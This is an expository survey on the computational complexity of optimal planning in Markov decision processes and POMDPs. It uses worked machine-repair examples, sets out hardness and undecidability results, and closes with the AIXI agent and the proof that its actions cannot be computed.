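# Computational limits on finding optimal policies, and the case for learning agents with bounded resources

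## Optimal policies and the cost of computing them

In artificial intelligence, economics and operations research, a policy is a rule for what a decision maker, called an agent, should do in each situation it may meet. An optimal policy has an expected total reward at least as high as any other policy's. In the 1950s, mathematicians worked out how to define optimal policies and how to compute them for small problems. For large problems the computation is often infeasible, and for some kinds of problem no program can do it. Researchers disagree about what an agent with limited time, memory and experience should aim for when it cannot compute an optimal policy.

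### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of a decision maker acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with four parts: a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows the current state.

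As Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, the Markov assumption means that once the present state is known, the past gives no further information about the future. This is a property of the model, not of the world. If an old machine breaks more often than a new one, the modeller can restore the assumption by including the machine's age in the state, but the model will then have more states.

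The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts, so an agent with a horizon of k steps maximises the expected sum of the next k rewards. Over an infinite horizon that sum may have no limit, so each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 then counts as 1 now, γ at the next step and γ² at the step after. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the discounted sum as the expected undiscounted reward from a run that has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

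The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward that the policy collects from that state onward. In a finite MDP with discounting, there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state and does not depend on the time step. A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within epsilon of the best achievable value.

Planning, or policy synthesis, means computing a policy from a complete and correct model. The planner is given T and R, so it never needs to try anything out. Learning is the task of an agent that lacks the model and has to discover what its actions do by taking them.

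### A machine that breaks down

A simple example is a machine that is either working or broken. A working machine earns 1 per step and has a 0.2 probability of being broken at the next step. When it is broken, its owner can leave it idle for a reward of 0, or pay 1 for a repair, after which it works at the next step. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner knows all these numbers, so this is a planning problem, and the only decision is whether to repair the machine when it is broken.

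The tool for solving it is the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is what the best action brings in now, plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. For the machine there are two such equations:

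V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [ 0.8 × V(working) + 0.2 × V(broken) ]

V(broken) = the larger of 0.9 × V(broken) and −1 + 0.9 × V(working)

Suppose that repair is the better choice. Then V(broken) = −1 + 0.9 × V(working), and substituting this into the first equation gives V(working) = 0.82 + 0.882 × V(working). A working machine is therefore worth about 6.95 and a broken one 5.25. Repair is indeed the better choice, because idling for a step and then repairing would be worth only 0.9 × 5.25, or 4.73. An owner who never repairs gets 0 from a broken machine and about 3.57 from a working one.

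Guessing and checking works for two states, but the general method is value iteration. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, puts the current values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the results as the new values, and repeats. After t sweeps, each state's value is exactly the best an agent can obtain from that state with t steps to go.

| Sweep | Working | Broken | Better action when broken |
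|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | idle |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.00 | idle |
| 3 | 2.24 | 0.55 | repair |
| 5 | 3.13 | 1.44 | repair |
| 10 | 4.70 | 3.00 | repair |
| 20 | 6.16 | 4.47 | repair |
| 50 | 6.92 | 5.22 | repair |
| Limit | 6.95 | 5.25 | repair |

With two steps to go, a repair costs 1 and brings back only 0.9, so idling is better. From the third sweep on, repairing is better. The values take much longer to settle than the choice does. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that the values must settle because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, which here reduces it by at least a tenth.

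Someone running the method does not know the limit, so they need a rule for stopping. Kaelbling and colleagues stop when no value changes by as much as ε in a sweep, which guarantees that the policy that acts on those values is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal at every state. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best, the owner has to wait until the changes fall below about 0.0056, which happens at sweep 47, although the policy was already right at sweep 3.

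Computing an optimal policy takes longer when the agent gives more weight to the future. Littman and colleagues constructed a three-state problem in which the agent chooses between one large penalty now and an endless series of small penalties whose discounted total is slightly worse. Value iteration selects the small penalties until it has run enough sweeps for their running total to exceed the large one. This takes about 22 sweeps with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 458 with 0.99.

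### From one machine to three hundred

Now the owner has n machines and one repairer, who can mend one machine per step. With a repairer for every machine, the problem would split into n separate single-machine problems. The machines also differ slightly in their earnings and breakdown rates, so counting the broken ones is not enough. The state must record whether each machine works, which gives 2^n states, and value iteration has to visit all of them in every sweep. Three machines have 8 states, thirty have about a billion, and three hundred have about 10^90, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

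Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality, and it affects even small problems. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts (is there mail, does the robot have it, has someone asked for coffee, does the robot have coffee) already make 400 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. Boutilier and colleagues point out that an operations researcher would often reduce the number by hand, leaving out features that seem irrelevant. A program that has to plan for whatever problem a user gives it has no such expert to help.

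### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the owner can see which machines are down. In the next example, she has a single machine again and cannot see whether it has failed. The machine keeps making parts either way, but each part has a 10% chance of being flawed if the machine is working and a 90% chance if it is broken. She sees each part but learns her earnings only at the end. This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation, depending on the last action and the state it led to.

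Suppose the machine is known to be working at the start, and the owner lets it run for two steps. If both parts are flawed, the chance that the machine is now broken is about 96 percent. If the first part is good and the second is flawed, the chance is about 72 percent. The latest observation is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on that observation has to treat them alike. In general, the agent needs memory to act well, so a policy for a POMDP is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations and actions.

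Kaelbling and colleagues describe two ways to write down such a policy. One replaces the history with a belief state, which is the probability of each world state given the agent's past actions and observations. The belief state keeps all the information in the history that is useful to the agent, and it turns the POMDP back into an MDP. But the new MDP has a continuum of states, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so a table can no longer list them.

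The other way is a policy tree. Its root holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to a node holding the next action. With two observations and ten decisions, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 nodes, matching the general formula in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). Each node can hold either of two actions, run on or repair, so there are 2^1023 deterministic policies, or about 10^308, and an eleventh decision would more than square that number.

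### Why a large number of policies proves nothing

It can be possible to find the best policy even when there are 10^308 or more to choose from. Ten of the visible machines with one repairer have 1,024 joint states and, counting the choices open in each state, about 10^779 policies. An ordinary laptop can find the best one in seconds using value iteration. Each sweep needs at most about 12 million multiplications, so a hundred sweeps need about a billion.

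The saving comes from the Bellman equation. Once the values of the next states are known, the best action in one state does not depend on which actions the policy takes in the others, so the method makes 1,024 small choices per sweep and never lists a whole policy. Building the solution of a long problem from the solutions of shorter ones in this way is called dynamic programming. Littman and colleagues explain that an MDP with N states and M actions has M^N policies, yet an optimal one can be found in time polynomial in N, M and the number of bits in the probabilities and costs. The proof rewrites the MDP as a linear program, with one variable for each state and one constraint for each state-action pair, and known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

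One slow method does not prove that a problem is hard. Policy iteration, another standard algorithm, starts from some policy, computes its values, switches to any actions that those values show to be better, and repeats. If it switches at all states at once, it takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. Littman and colleagues contrast this with a variant that switches at one state at a time. Melekopoglou and Condon devised a family of problems on which the variant goes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies before it reaches the optimal one, where N is the number of states. For 100 states, that is about 280 trillion policies, even though the starting policy differs from the optimal one at only one state.

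Algorithms can also reduce the computation needed when states are hidden. In principle, every policy tree could be the best one for some belief state, but Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems to happen rarely, and their algorithm discards trees that are never best. To determine whether a better algorithm could always avoid the explosion, we need an argument that covers all possible algorithms.

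### Reductions and complexity classes

That argument is the reduction. A reduction is a fast procedure that translates every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B would then give a fast algorithm for A, so if A has no fast algorithm, neither has B. The theory mostly deals in yes-or-no questions, and the one for planning is usually "is there a policy with a value of at least v?" It sorts such questions into classes by the resources they demand as the input grows longer:

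- P holds the problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows like n² or n³, or some other fixed power of the input length n.
- NP holds the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take far longer than checking it.
- PSPACE holds the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
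- EXP holds the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, such as 2^n.
- NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P: every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time, and the proof itself may be exponentially long.
- An undecidable problem lies outside all of these. No program answers every instance of it correctly, even with unlimited time and memory.

Each of the five classes contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nearly all specialists expect that P differs from NP and from PSPACE, but nobody has proved either, so hardness for NP or PSPACE rules out a fast algorithm only if the classes do differ. P has been proved to differ from EXP, so hardness for EXP rules out a fast algorithm without any such assumption. These results concern the worst case. They rule out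 an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but many instances may still be easy.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that solving MDPs whose states are listed in full is P-complete, a result that Littman and colleagues review. These MDPs can therefore be solved in polynomial time, but probably not with an enormous speedup from running on many processors at once. A parallel method with such a speedup exists when actions have deterministic outcomes, so randomness adds to the difficulty.

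The positive result depends on the input being a full list of states, because running time is measured against the length of the input. Someone can describe three hundred machines in three hundred lines, one for each machine's earnings and breakdown rate, but the list of their joint states would have 10^90 entries. An algorithm that takes time polynomial in the length of the list therefore takes time exponential in the length of the description. Littman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their result, and much of the proved hardness of planning concerns either short descriptions of this kind or hidden states.

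### Time, memory and experience

An agent can run short of memory as well as computing time. A policy for thirty machines, written as a table, has about a billion entries and fits on a phone, but a table for three hundred machines would be too large for any computer to store. A policy tree for forty decisions with two possible observations each time has about a trillion nodes. An agent can sometimes save memory by computing for longer. For example, it can work out its first action by going through the tree one branch at a time and storing only the current branch, but then it has to repeat much of the work at the next decision.

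The third resource is experience, which only a learner needs. An owner who does not know the breakdown rate must estimate it by watching the machine. After 100 steps with the machine working, her estimate will typically be off from the true 0.2 by about 0.04, and halving that error takes four times as many steps. A rough estimate is enough here, since repair remains the better choice for any breakdown chance below 8/9. She needs much more experience when two actions are closer in value or a state comes up rarely. The amount of experience needed to learn a good policy is the problem's sample complexity, and it limits even a learner with unlimited computing time.

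## What has been proved about the difficulty of finding an optimal policy

The computing time and memory that planning requires depend on the form in which the problem is described, what the agent can see while acting, and how long it acts. The table lists the main results for planning with a complete and correct model, roughly from easiest to hardest. The last column gives any unproved assumption used to conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

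| What the planner receives | What it has to decide | Difficulty | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP with every state listed | Is there a policy with a value of at least v? | P-complete | (a polynomial-time algorithm exists) |
| POMDP with every state listed, short horizon | Is there a memoryless policy with a value of at least v? | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| POMDP with every state listed, short horizon | Is there any policy with a value of at least v? | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
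| MDP described by variables | Is there a policy that reaches the goal with a high enough probability? | EXP-complete | none |
| The same kind of POMDP, but with two or more agents who see different things | Is there a joint policy with a value of at least v? | NEXP-complete | none |
| Formula in temporal logic | Is there a program that satisfies the formula whatever inputs arrive? | complete for doubly exponential time | none |
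| POMDP with every state listed, infinite horizon, discounting | Is there a policy with a value above v? | undecidable, though a program can approximate the best value | none |
| POMDP with every state listed, infinite horizon, average reward | Is there a policy with a value above v? | undecidable, and no program can approximate the best value | none |

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved their results for listed MDPs and finite-horizon POMDPs in the same 1987 paper. Both results depend on a convention about the horizon. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, require the horizon to be shorter than the number of states. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, write it in unary, so a horizon of a thousand steps adds a thousand symbols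 to the input. If the horizon were written in ordinary digits, thirty digits could specify about 10^30 steps, and the upper bounds might no longer hold.

### A hidden clause

Finding an optimal policy is in P when the agent can observe the state, but becomes NP-hard when the state is hidden. The proof is a reduction from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT instance is a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", with at most three terms each, and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true.

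To turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a planning problem, let the environment pick one clause uniformly at random without showing the agent which. The agent then sets the variables to true or false, one per step, in a fixed order. It earns 1 at the end if the chosen clause is true and 0 otherwise. The environment only has to track the chosen clause, how many variables have been set, and whether any of them has made the clause true. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) gives a version with nm + n + 3 states. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a problem with 40,103 states, which is small for a computer.

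The agent sees nothing, so a deterministic policy is a list of n settings. Its value is the fraction of clauses that those settings make true, and choosing at random among several lists only averages their values. The best value is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m if it is not. A fast algorithm for the planning problem would give a fast algorithm for 3SAT.

The smallest interesting case is the formula "x and not-x", which has two clauses. An agent that sets x to true wins if the drawn clause is x and loses if it is not-x, and setting x to false does the reverse, so the best value is 1/2. If the agent could see the drawn clause, it would set x to match and win every time. The same holds for every formula, because the agent would only have to make that one clause true, which takes no search.

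An agent that cannot tell two states apart must choose the same action in both, so a planner cannot choose the action for each state separately, as value iteration does. Here, a single assignment of truth values must satisfy all m clauses, and finding such an assignment is the hard part of 3SAT.

Checking a proposed list is easy, so the problem is also in NP, and planning for an agent that sees nothing is therefore NP-complete. The result for memoryless policies, which choose each action from the latest observation alone, has a similar proof. Lusena and colleagues describe a process that presents the formula to the agent term by term. At each term, the agent sees only the variable's name and must choose its value. A memoryless policy has to give the same variable the same value every time it appears, and it earns 1 only if these values make every clause true. An agent that could count its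 steps could easily earn 1 by giving the same variable different values at different steps.

In that construction, every policy has a value of either 0 or 1. Therefore, as Lusena and colleagues point out, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a memoryless policy that is at least as good as the average memoryless policy, unless P equals NP.

### From a formula to a game

A POMDP agent usually sees something and can react to it, which makes planning even harder. The proof is a reduction from the standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified formula is true. In these formulas, "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of the clauses.

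A clause is again drawn at random and hidden from the agent. The agent sets the variables that follow "there is", coin flips set those that follow "for every", and the agent sees each flip before it moves on. Take the two clauses "x or not-y" and "not-x or y", which are both true exactly when x equals y. The formula "for every y there is an x that makes both clauses true" is true, and the agent can reach a value of 1 by setting x to match the coin flip for y. The formula is false if the order is reversed to "there is an x such that for every y both clauses are true", because the agent must then set x before the flip. x and y differ half the time, which makes one of the two clauses false, and the hidden clause is the false one in half of those cases, so the best value is 3/4.

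In general, the value is 1 if and only if the agent can reply to every sequence of flips in a way that makes all the clauses true, which is what it means for the formula to be true. Each reply may depend on all the earlier flips, so the policy is a tree that can have exponentially many branches, and the guess-and-check argument for NP no longer works. A planner can still compute the value with polynomial memory by working through the tree one branch at a time, and so the problem is PSPACE-complete.

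### Close to optimal is also hard

The reduction to quantified formulas does not rule out a fast algorithm for finding nearly optimal policies. A false formula with 10 clauses and 20 coin flips may fail on only one clause, for one sequence of flips. The best value is then about one ten-millionth below 1, and an approximate answer would not reveal the difference.

Lusena and colleagues prove that, for an agent that sees nothing, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best value unless P equals NP. They chain together m² copies of the hidden-clause problem, where m is the number of clauses, and reward the agent only if it gets through all of them. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can repeat the right settings and receive a reward of 1. If not, its chance of getting through each round is at most 1 − 1/m, whatever it does. With 10 clauses and 100 rounds,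 its value is then below 0.00003. An algorithm that guaranteed even one percent of the best value would therefore distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

For agents that observe and remember, chaining is not enough, because the value for a false formula can start very close to 1. Lusena and colleagues therefore use a theorem of Adi Shamir's, which turns any PSPACE question into a game against coin flips that the best player wins either almost always or almost never. The agent has to show that the whole formula is true, so after the flips the process goes through the clauses, and the agent must give the value of each variable in them. The agent could cheat by changing a variable's value to satisfy the current clause. A process that stored all n values would need at least 2^n states, which is too many to list. Instead, it stores the value of one variable, chosen at random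 and kept secret from the agent. If the agent later contradicts that value, it loses all further reward.

Over k rounds, the agent can collect at least k(1 − 2^−c) if the answer to the original question is yes, and at most k × 2^−c + 2n if it is no. Here n is the number of variables and c is a constant the game's designer can choose. With 50 variables, c = 10 and 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 9,990 and 110. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best value of a finite-horizon POMDP within any constant factor.

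An additive guarantee, such as "within 5 of the best", is no easier to achieve when rewards can be of any size, because multiplying every reward by a million turns an error of 5 into an error of five millionths on the original scale. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, credit Golowich and colleagues with a separate 2022 hardness proof for additive error.

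The theorem is about computing a value, but the difficulty also applies to an agent that only works out a good action at each step, without computing a value or writing down its policy. If a program could do this quickly in every POMDP, anyone could run it many times in a simulator and average its rewards. With bounds as far apart as 9,990 and 110, a modest number of runs would be enough to tell which case holds. A fast program for acting well would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, which specialists consider about as unlikely as P equalling PSPACE.

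### Short descriptions of large problems

In an MDP the agent observes the full state, and planning is hard only when there are too many states to list. The usual short description of such a problem gives a set of true-or-false variables and, for each action, a rule for how each variable changes. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, gives the example of building a sand castle, with two variables, moat and castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/4 without a moat and 1/2 with one.

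Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider the problem of deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. They report that it is EXP-complete if the agent may take any number of steps, and PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The version with unlimited steps therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

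Lusena and colleagues' proof uses logic circuits. A circuit of AND and OR gates becomes an MDP in which the agent starts at the output and moves back towards the inputs. At an OR gate the agent chooses which wire to follow, and at an AND gate a coin flip decides. The agent can guarantee ending at an input of 1 if and only if the circuit outputs 1. (NOT gates need one extra bit of state.) Evaluating a circuit listed gate by gate is P-complete, so solving a listed MDP is at least that hard. If the input is instead a small circuit that computes the wiring of an exponentially larger one, evaluating the larger circuit is EXP-complete. The same construction turns it into an MDP described by variables, so solving such an MDP is at least that hard.

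Lusena and colleagues extend the result to approximation within any fixed additive error. This extension is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses rewards too large to write out in full, and a fixed error is tiny compared with them.

An optimal policy for such a problem can be too long to write down, so Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk also study plans of limited size. For the simplest kind, a fixed list of actions, computing a given plan's chance of success amounts to counting over exponentially many outcomes. Finding a good plan also requires searching among the possible plans. The exact complexity class of this problem is NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

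### Two agents who cannot compare notes

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman consider a team of agents that share one reward but observe different things, such as two robots pushing a box without communicating. A planner computes their policies together in advance, and each agent then acts on its own history of observations. This planning problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. For three or more, it is NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state.

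The reduction starts from a tiling problem. The input gives a few types of square tile, rules for which types may lie next to each other, and a number n. The task is to tile an n-by-n floor according to these rules, with a given tile in the corner. Because n is written in digits, a short input can describe an enormous floor.

In the planning problem, the environment picks two squares of the floor at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a type of tile. The pair loses 1 if they were shown the same square and named different tiles, if their squares are neighbours and the tiles do not match, or if the corner gets the wrong tile. The environment picks the squares one bit at a time and tracks only how they are related, so it needs few states. A floor 1,024 squares wide has about a million squares, but picking two of them takes 40 steps.

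The agents can be certain of losing nothing only if they agree in advance on a correct tiling of the whole floor. A single agent that saw both squares would need only two tiles that fit together. This is the same device as the hidden clause, but the agents must now agree on something exponentially larger than the input. Because P differs from NEXP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Bernstein and colleagues expect that any algorithm will need doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n), in the worst case, whereas a single agent's finite-horizon problem takes only exponential time.

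### Specifications in temporal logic

Engineers who design controllers often have no reward function. They may instead have a list of requirements, such as "every request eventually gets a grant" and "no two users hold a grant at once". Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements about sequences of events. The synthesis problem is to turn a formula in this language into a program whose outputs satisfy the formula for every possible sequence of inputs. The problem involves no probabilities.

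Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The standard algorithm turns the formula into a machine that checks a sequence of events, and this machine can be exponentially larger than the formula. The algorithm then makes the machine deterministic, which can enlarge it exponentially again. Finally, it solves a game on the resulting machine between the program and its inputs.

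A short formula can also require a lot of memory. Suppose the program reads a stream of words, each n bits long, and at a signal must report whether the next word has appeared before. It must remember which of the 2^n possible words it has seen, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of them. For ten-bit words, a table with one row for each set would have about 10^308 rows.

### Acting forever

When the horizon is infinite and the state is hidden, no algorithm can answer some questions about optimal policies. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) starts from the probabilistic finite automaton. This machine has finitely many states, reads a string letter by letter, moves between states at random in a way that depends on the letter, and accepts or rejects at the end. No algorithm can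 determine, for every such automaton, whether some string has a probability of acceptance above a given threshold. If the letters are actions and the agent observes nothing, a string is a plan and acceptance is success, so no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists. Trying all plans in order of length would eventually find a good enough plan if one exists, but would never end otherwise.

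Madani and colleagues extend the result to infinite-horizon POMDPs, with and without discounting. In the discounted case, however, undecidability covers only exact comparison with a threshold. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R. All the reward after the first T steps is then worth at most γ^T × R/(1 − γ) today. A planner can solve the T-step problem, which is finite, and conclude that

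V_T ≤ V ≤ V_T + γ^T × R/(1 − γ),

where V_T is the best value over T steps and V is the best value over the infinite horizon. By making T large enough, it can get within any epsilon of V, and the policy it has found for the first T steps is epsilon-optimal whatever the agent does afterwards. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps are enough for an error of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 688. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) gives a test that can stop the computation earlier, based on how much the values changed in the last sweep.

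The literature is inconsistent on this point. Boutilier and colleagues write in their survey that finding "optimal or near-optimal" solutions to the discounted problem is undecidable. If near-optimal means within a fixed epsilon, the bounds above show this is wrong. The claim probably comes from a paper by Madani and colleagues published in 1999, the year the survey first appeared. That paper's abstract extends the results to approximation without any restriction. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), limits the extension to "undiscounted objective functions". Lusena and colleagues also list infinite-horizon approximation as uncomputable in their overview, but the theorem they prove is about average reward.

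The bounds also show that the undecidability comes from cases where V exactly equals the threshold v. To find out whether V is above v, a program can increase T until the lower bound rises above v or the upper bound falls below it. The program runs forever only when V equals v, and no program can recognise every such tie. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) contains a version of this argument for POMDPs whose probabilities are uncertain.

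The question is limit computable, because a program that answers "no" until the lower bound passes v, and "yes" from then on, eventually settles on the right answer in every case, though in a tie nobody can tell that it has settled. An agent that must find the exactly best action may wait forever when two actions are tied, but an agent that accepts a loss of epsilon can always stop. It must still do the computation for the finite problem, which grows rapidly with the number of decisions. With two possible observations, a policy tree for 44 decisions has about 18 trillion nodes, and one for 688 decisions has about 10^207.

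Without discounting, the distant future never becomes negligible, and approximation also fails. Lusena and colleagues use a construction of Madani's that turns any computer program into a POMDP in which the agent sees nothing. The best average reward is close to 1 if the program eventually halts and close to 0 if it runs forever. Even a rough estimate of that reward would therefore show whether the program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

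A small change to an undiscounted question can make it undecidable. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, consider an agent that wants to reach a target state. Whether some policy reaches it with probability exactly 1 can be decided in exponential time, but it is undecidable whether policies can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1. The two questions have different answers for an agent that sees nothing and can either wait or commit. Each wait has a 1/2 chance of moving it to a second state. Committing from that state succeeds, but committing earlier fails permanently. Ten waits bring the probability of success to 99.9 percent, but no number of waits brings it to 1.

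Asadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 becomes NP-complete if the policy is limited to a fixed amount of memory. The problem is still hard, but an algorithm can solve it because it no longer has to consider policies of unlimited size.

### Seeing the state now and then

Bovy and colleagues recently studied whether planning becomes easier when an agent sees the exact state with a fixed probability at each step, say 1/2, and otherwise sees nothing. Finding the best value remains NP-complete. If the agent also gets partial information at the other steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard. The proofs reuse the constructions with logical formulas. Because the agent might never see the state, it must also be prepared for that case to reach the highest possible value.

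These proofs cover only exact optimality. Over 100 steps, the chance of never seeing the state is about 10^−30, so a policy that fails only then loses almost nothing. Dobson and colleagues show that an algorithm can find an epsilon-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n), if an observer can always guess the current state from the latest observation with at least some fixed chance of being right. They also report a matching lower bound from Golowich and colleagues, who show that no algorithm does substantially better, even in a class of problems with more informative observations, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average* (2026) gives an explicit cut-off horizon for approximating average reward in POMDPs that sometimes reveal the state.

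Uncertainty about the model can make finding an optimal policy as hard as a hidden state does. Bovy and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment is one of several listed models and wants the best guaranteed value across all of them. For fully observed MDPs, this raises the difficulty from P to PSPACE-complete, because the agent has to infer from what happens which model it is in. For agents that see nothing, the problem stays NP-complete, because a random choice among several such environments is equivalent to one larger environment of the same kind.

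Extra information can also make planning harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that exact planning is NP-hard for agents that can see, before they act, where their possible actions would lead over the next two or more steps. This information cannot lower the best achievable value, but the policy must specify an action for every combination of outcomes the agent might foresee.

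### Easy instances of hard problems

These are worst-case theorems, and the hard instances in their proofs are logical formulas, circuits and tilings encoded as planning problems. Maintaining three hundred machines with one repairer is also an MDP with a short description, but the EXP-completeness of such MDPs in general does not show that this one is hard. The machines affect each other only through the shared repairer, and a planner may be able to exploit that. According to the look-ahead paper, its hardness proof needs dense and irregular transitions and no longer applies when the discount factor is below 0.5.

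The theorems concern how the number of steps grows with problem size n, not the size at which a problem becomes infeasible. For example, an algorithm that takes 1.01^n steps is exponential but needs only about 21,000 steps for n = 1,000. An exponential algorithm may therefore be fast enough for every problem a particular user has.

The theorems rule out a planner that is both fast and provably close to optimal on every POMDP, unless the complexity classes are equal. Lusena and colleagues conclude that developers should not pursue both guarantees at once, and that experiments may be the best way to judge an approximation algorithm in reasonable time.

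## The view that the unbounded optimum should remain the standard

The hardness results show how much computation it can take to find an optimal policy, but they do not show that an agent should aim for anything else. Some researchers therefore first define what an agent should do if computation were unlimited, then look for practical ways to come close to it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Patrick Hayes set out a version of this approach in 1969. They divided the problem into two tasks. The first was to represent the world so that the right action follows from the facts, and the second was to find that action in practice. They observed that most earlier work had addressed the second task, and they devoted their paper to the first.

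*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues for starting with a definition of optimal behavior. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess and NP-complete problems would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has stated exactly what a program for these tasks has to compute. A definition also lets researchers judge how good an approximation is. Searching the whole game tree would give perfect chess, and practical programs adapt that idea by cutting the tree short and estimating the rest. Value iteration can stop early with a known error because the Bellman equation fixes the values it converges to.

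### How AIXI chooses an action

The fullest example of this approach is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The owner in the earlier examples knew how often her machine broke down. AIXI starts without a model, and assumes only that some program could compute how the environment responds. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If its lifetime is m steps, its action at step k is

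a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ over e_k … max over a_m of Σ over e_m of [ r_k + … + r_m ] × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- q stands for a program on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. The sum includes every program that outputs exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m when it receives the actions a_1 to a_m. A program that disagrees with anything the agent has already seen drops out.
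- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating maxima and sums are the look-ahead of a policy tree. The agent averages over the percepts it might receive and picks the best action for each.

Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's history. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for every move to the left. The other is 13 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for every move to the right. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−13, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the agent moves left. If it earns nothing, the 10-bit program is ruled out and the agent moves right from then on. Over a lifetime of ten steps, its expected total reward is about 9.89. The real formula includes infinitely many programs, and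 the agent has to plan for all of them at once. In effect, AIXI solves one enormous POMDP in which the hidden state includes the program that runs the world.

AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, so no agent can have a higher average. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score.

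### Which versions of AIXI a program can approach

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine the formula uses. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If a program did compute them, someone could build an environment that runs the program, gives the agent a reward of 0 as long as its actions match the program's output, and gives it 1 at every step after its first departure. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some weight w above zero. While AIXI follows the program's output, it receives 0 and learns to expect this, so the value it expects eventually falls below w. But departing would be worth at least w, because the environment that rewards departures has at least that much weight. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

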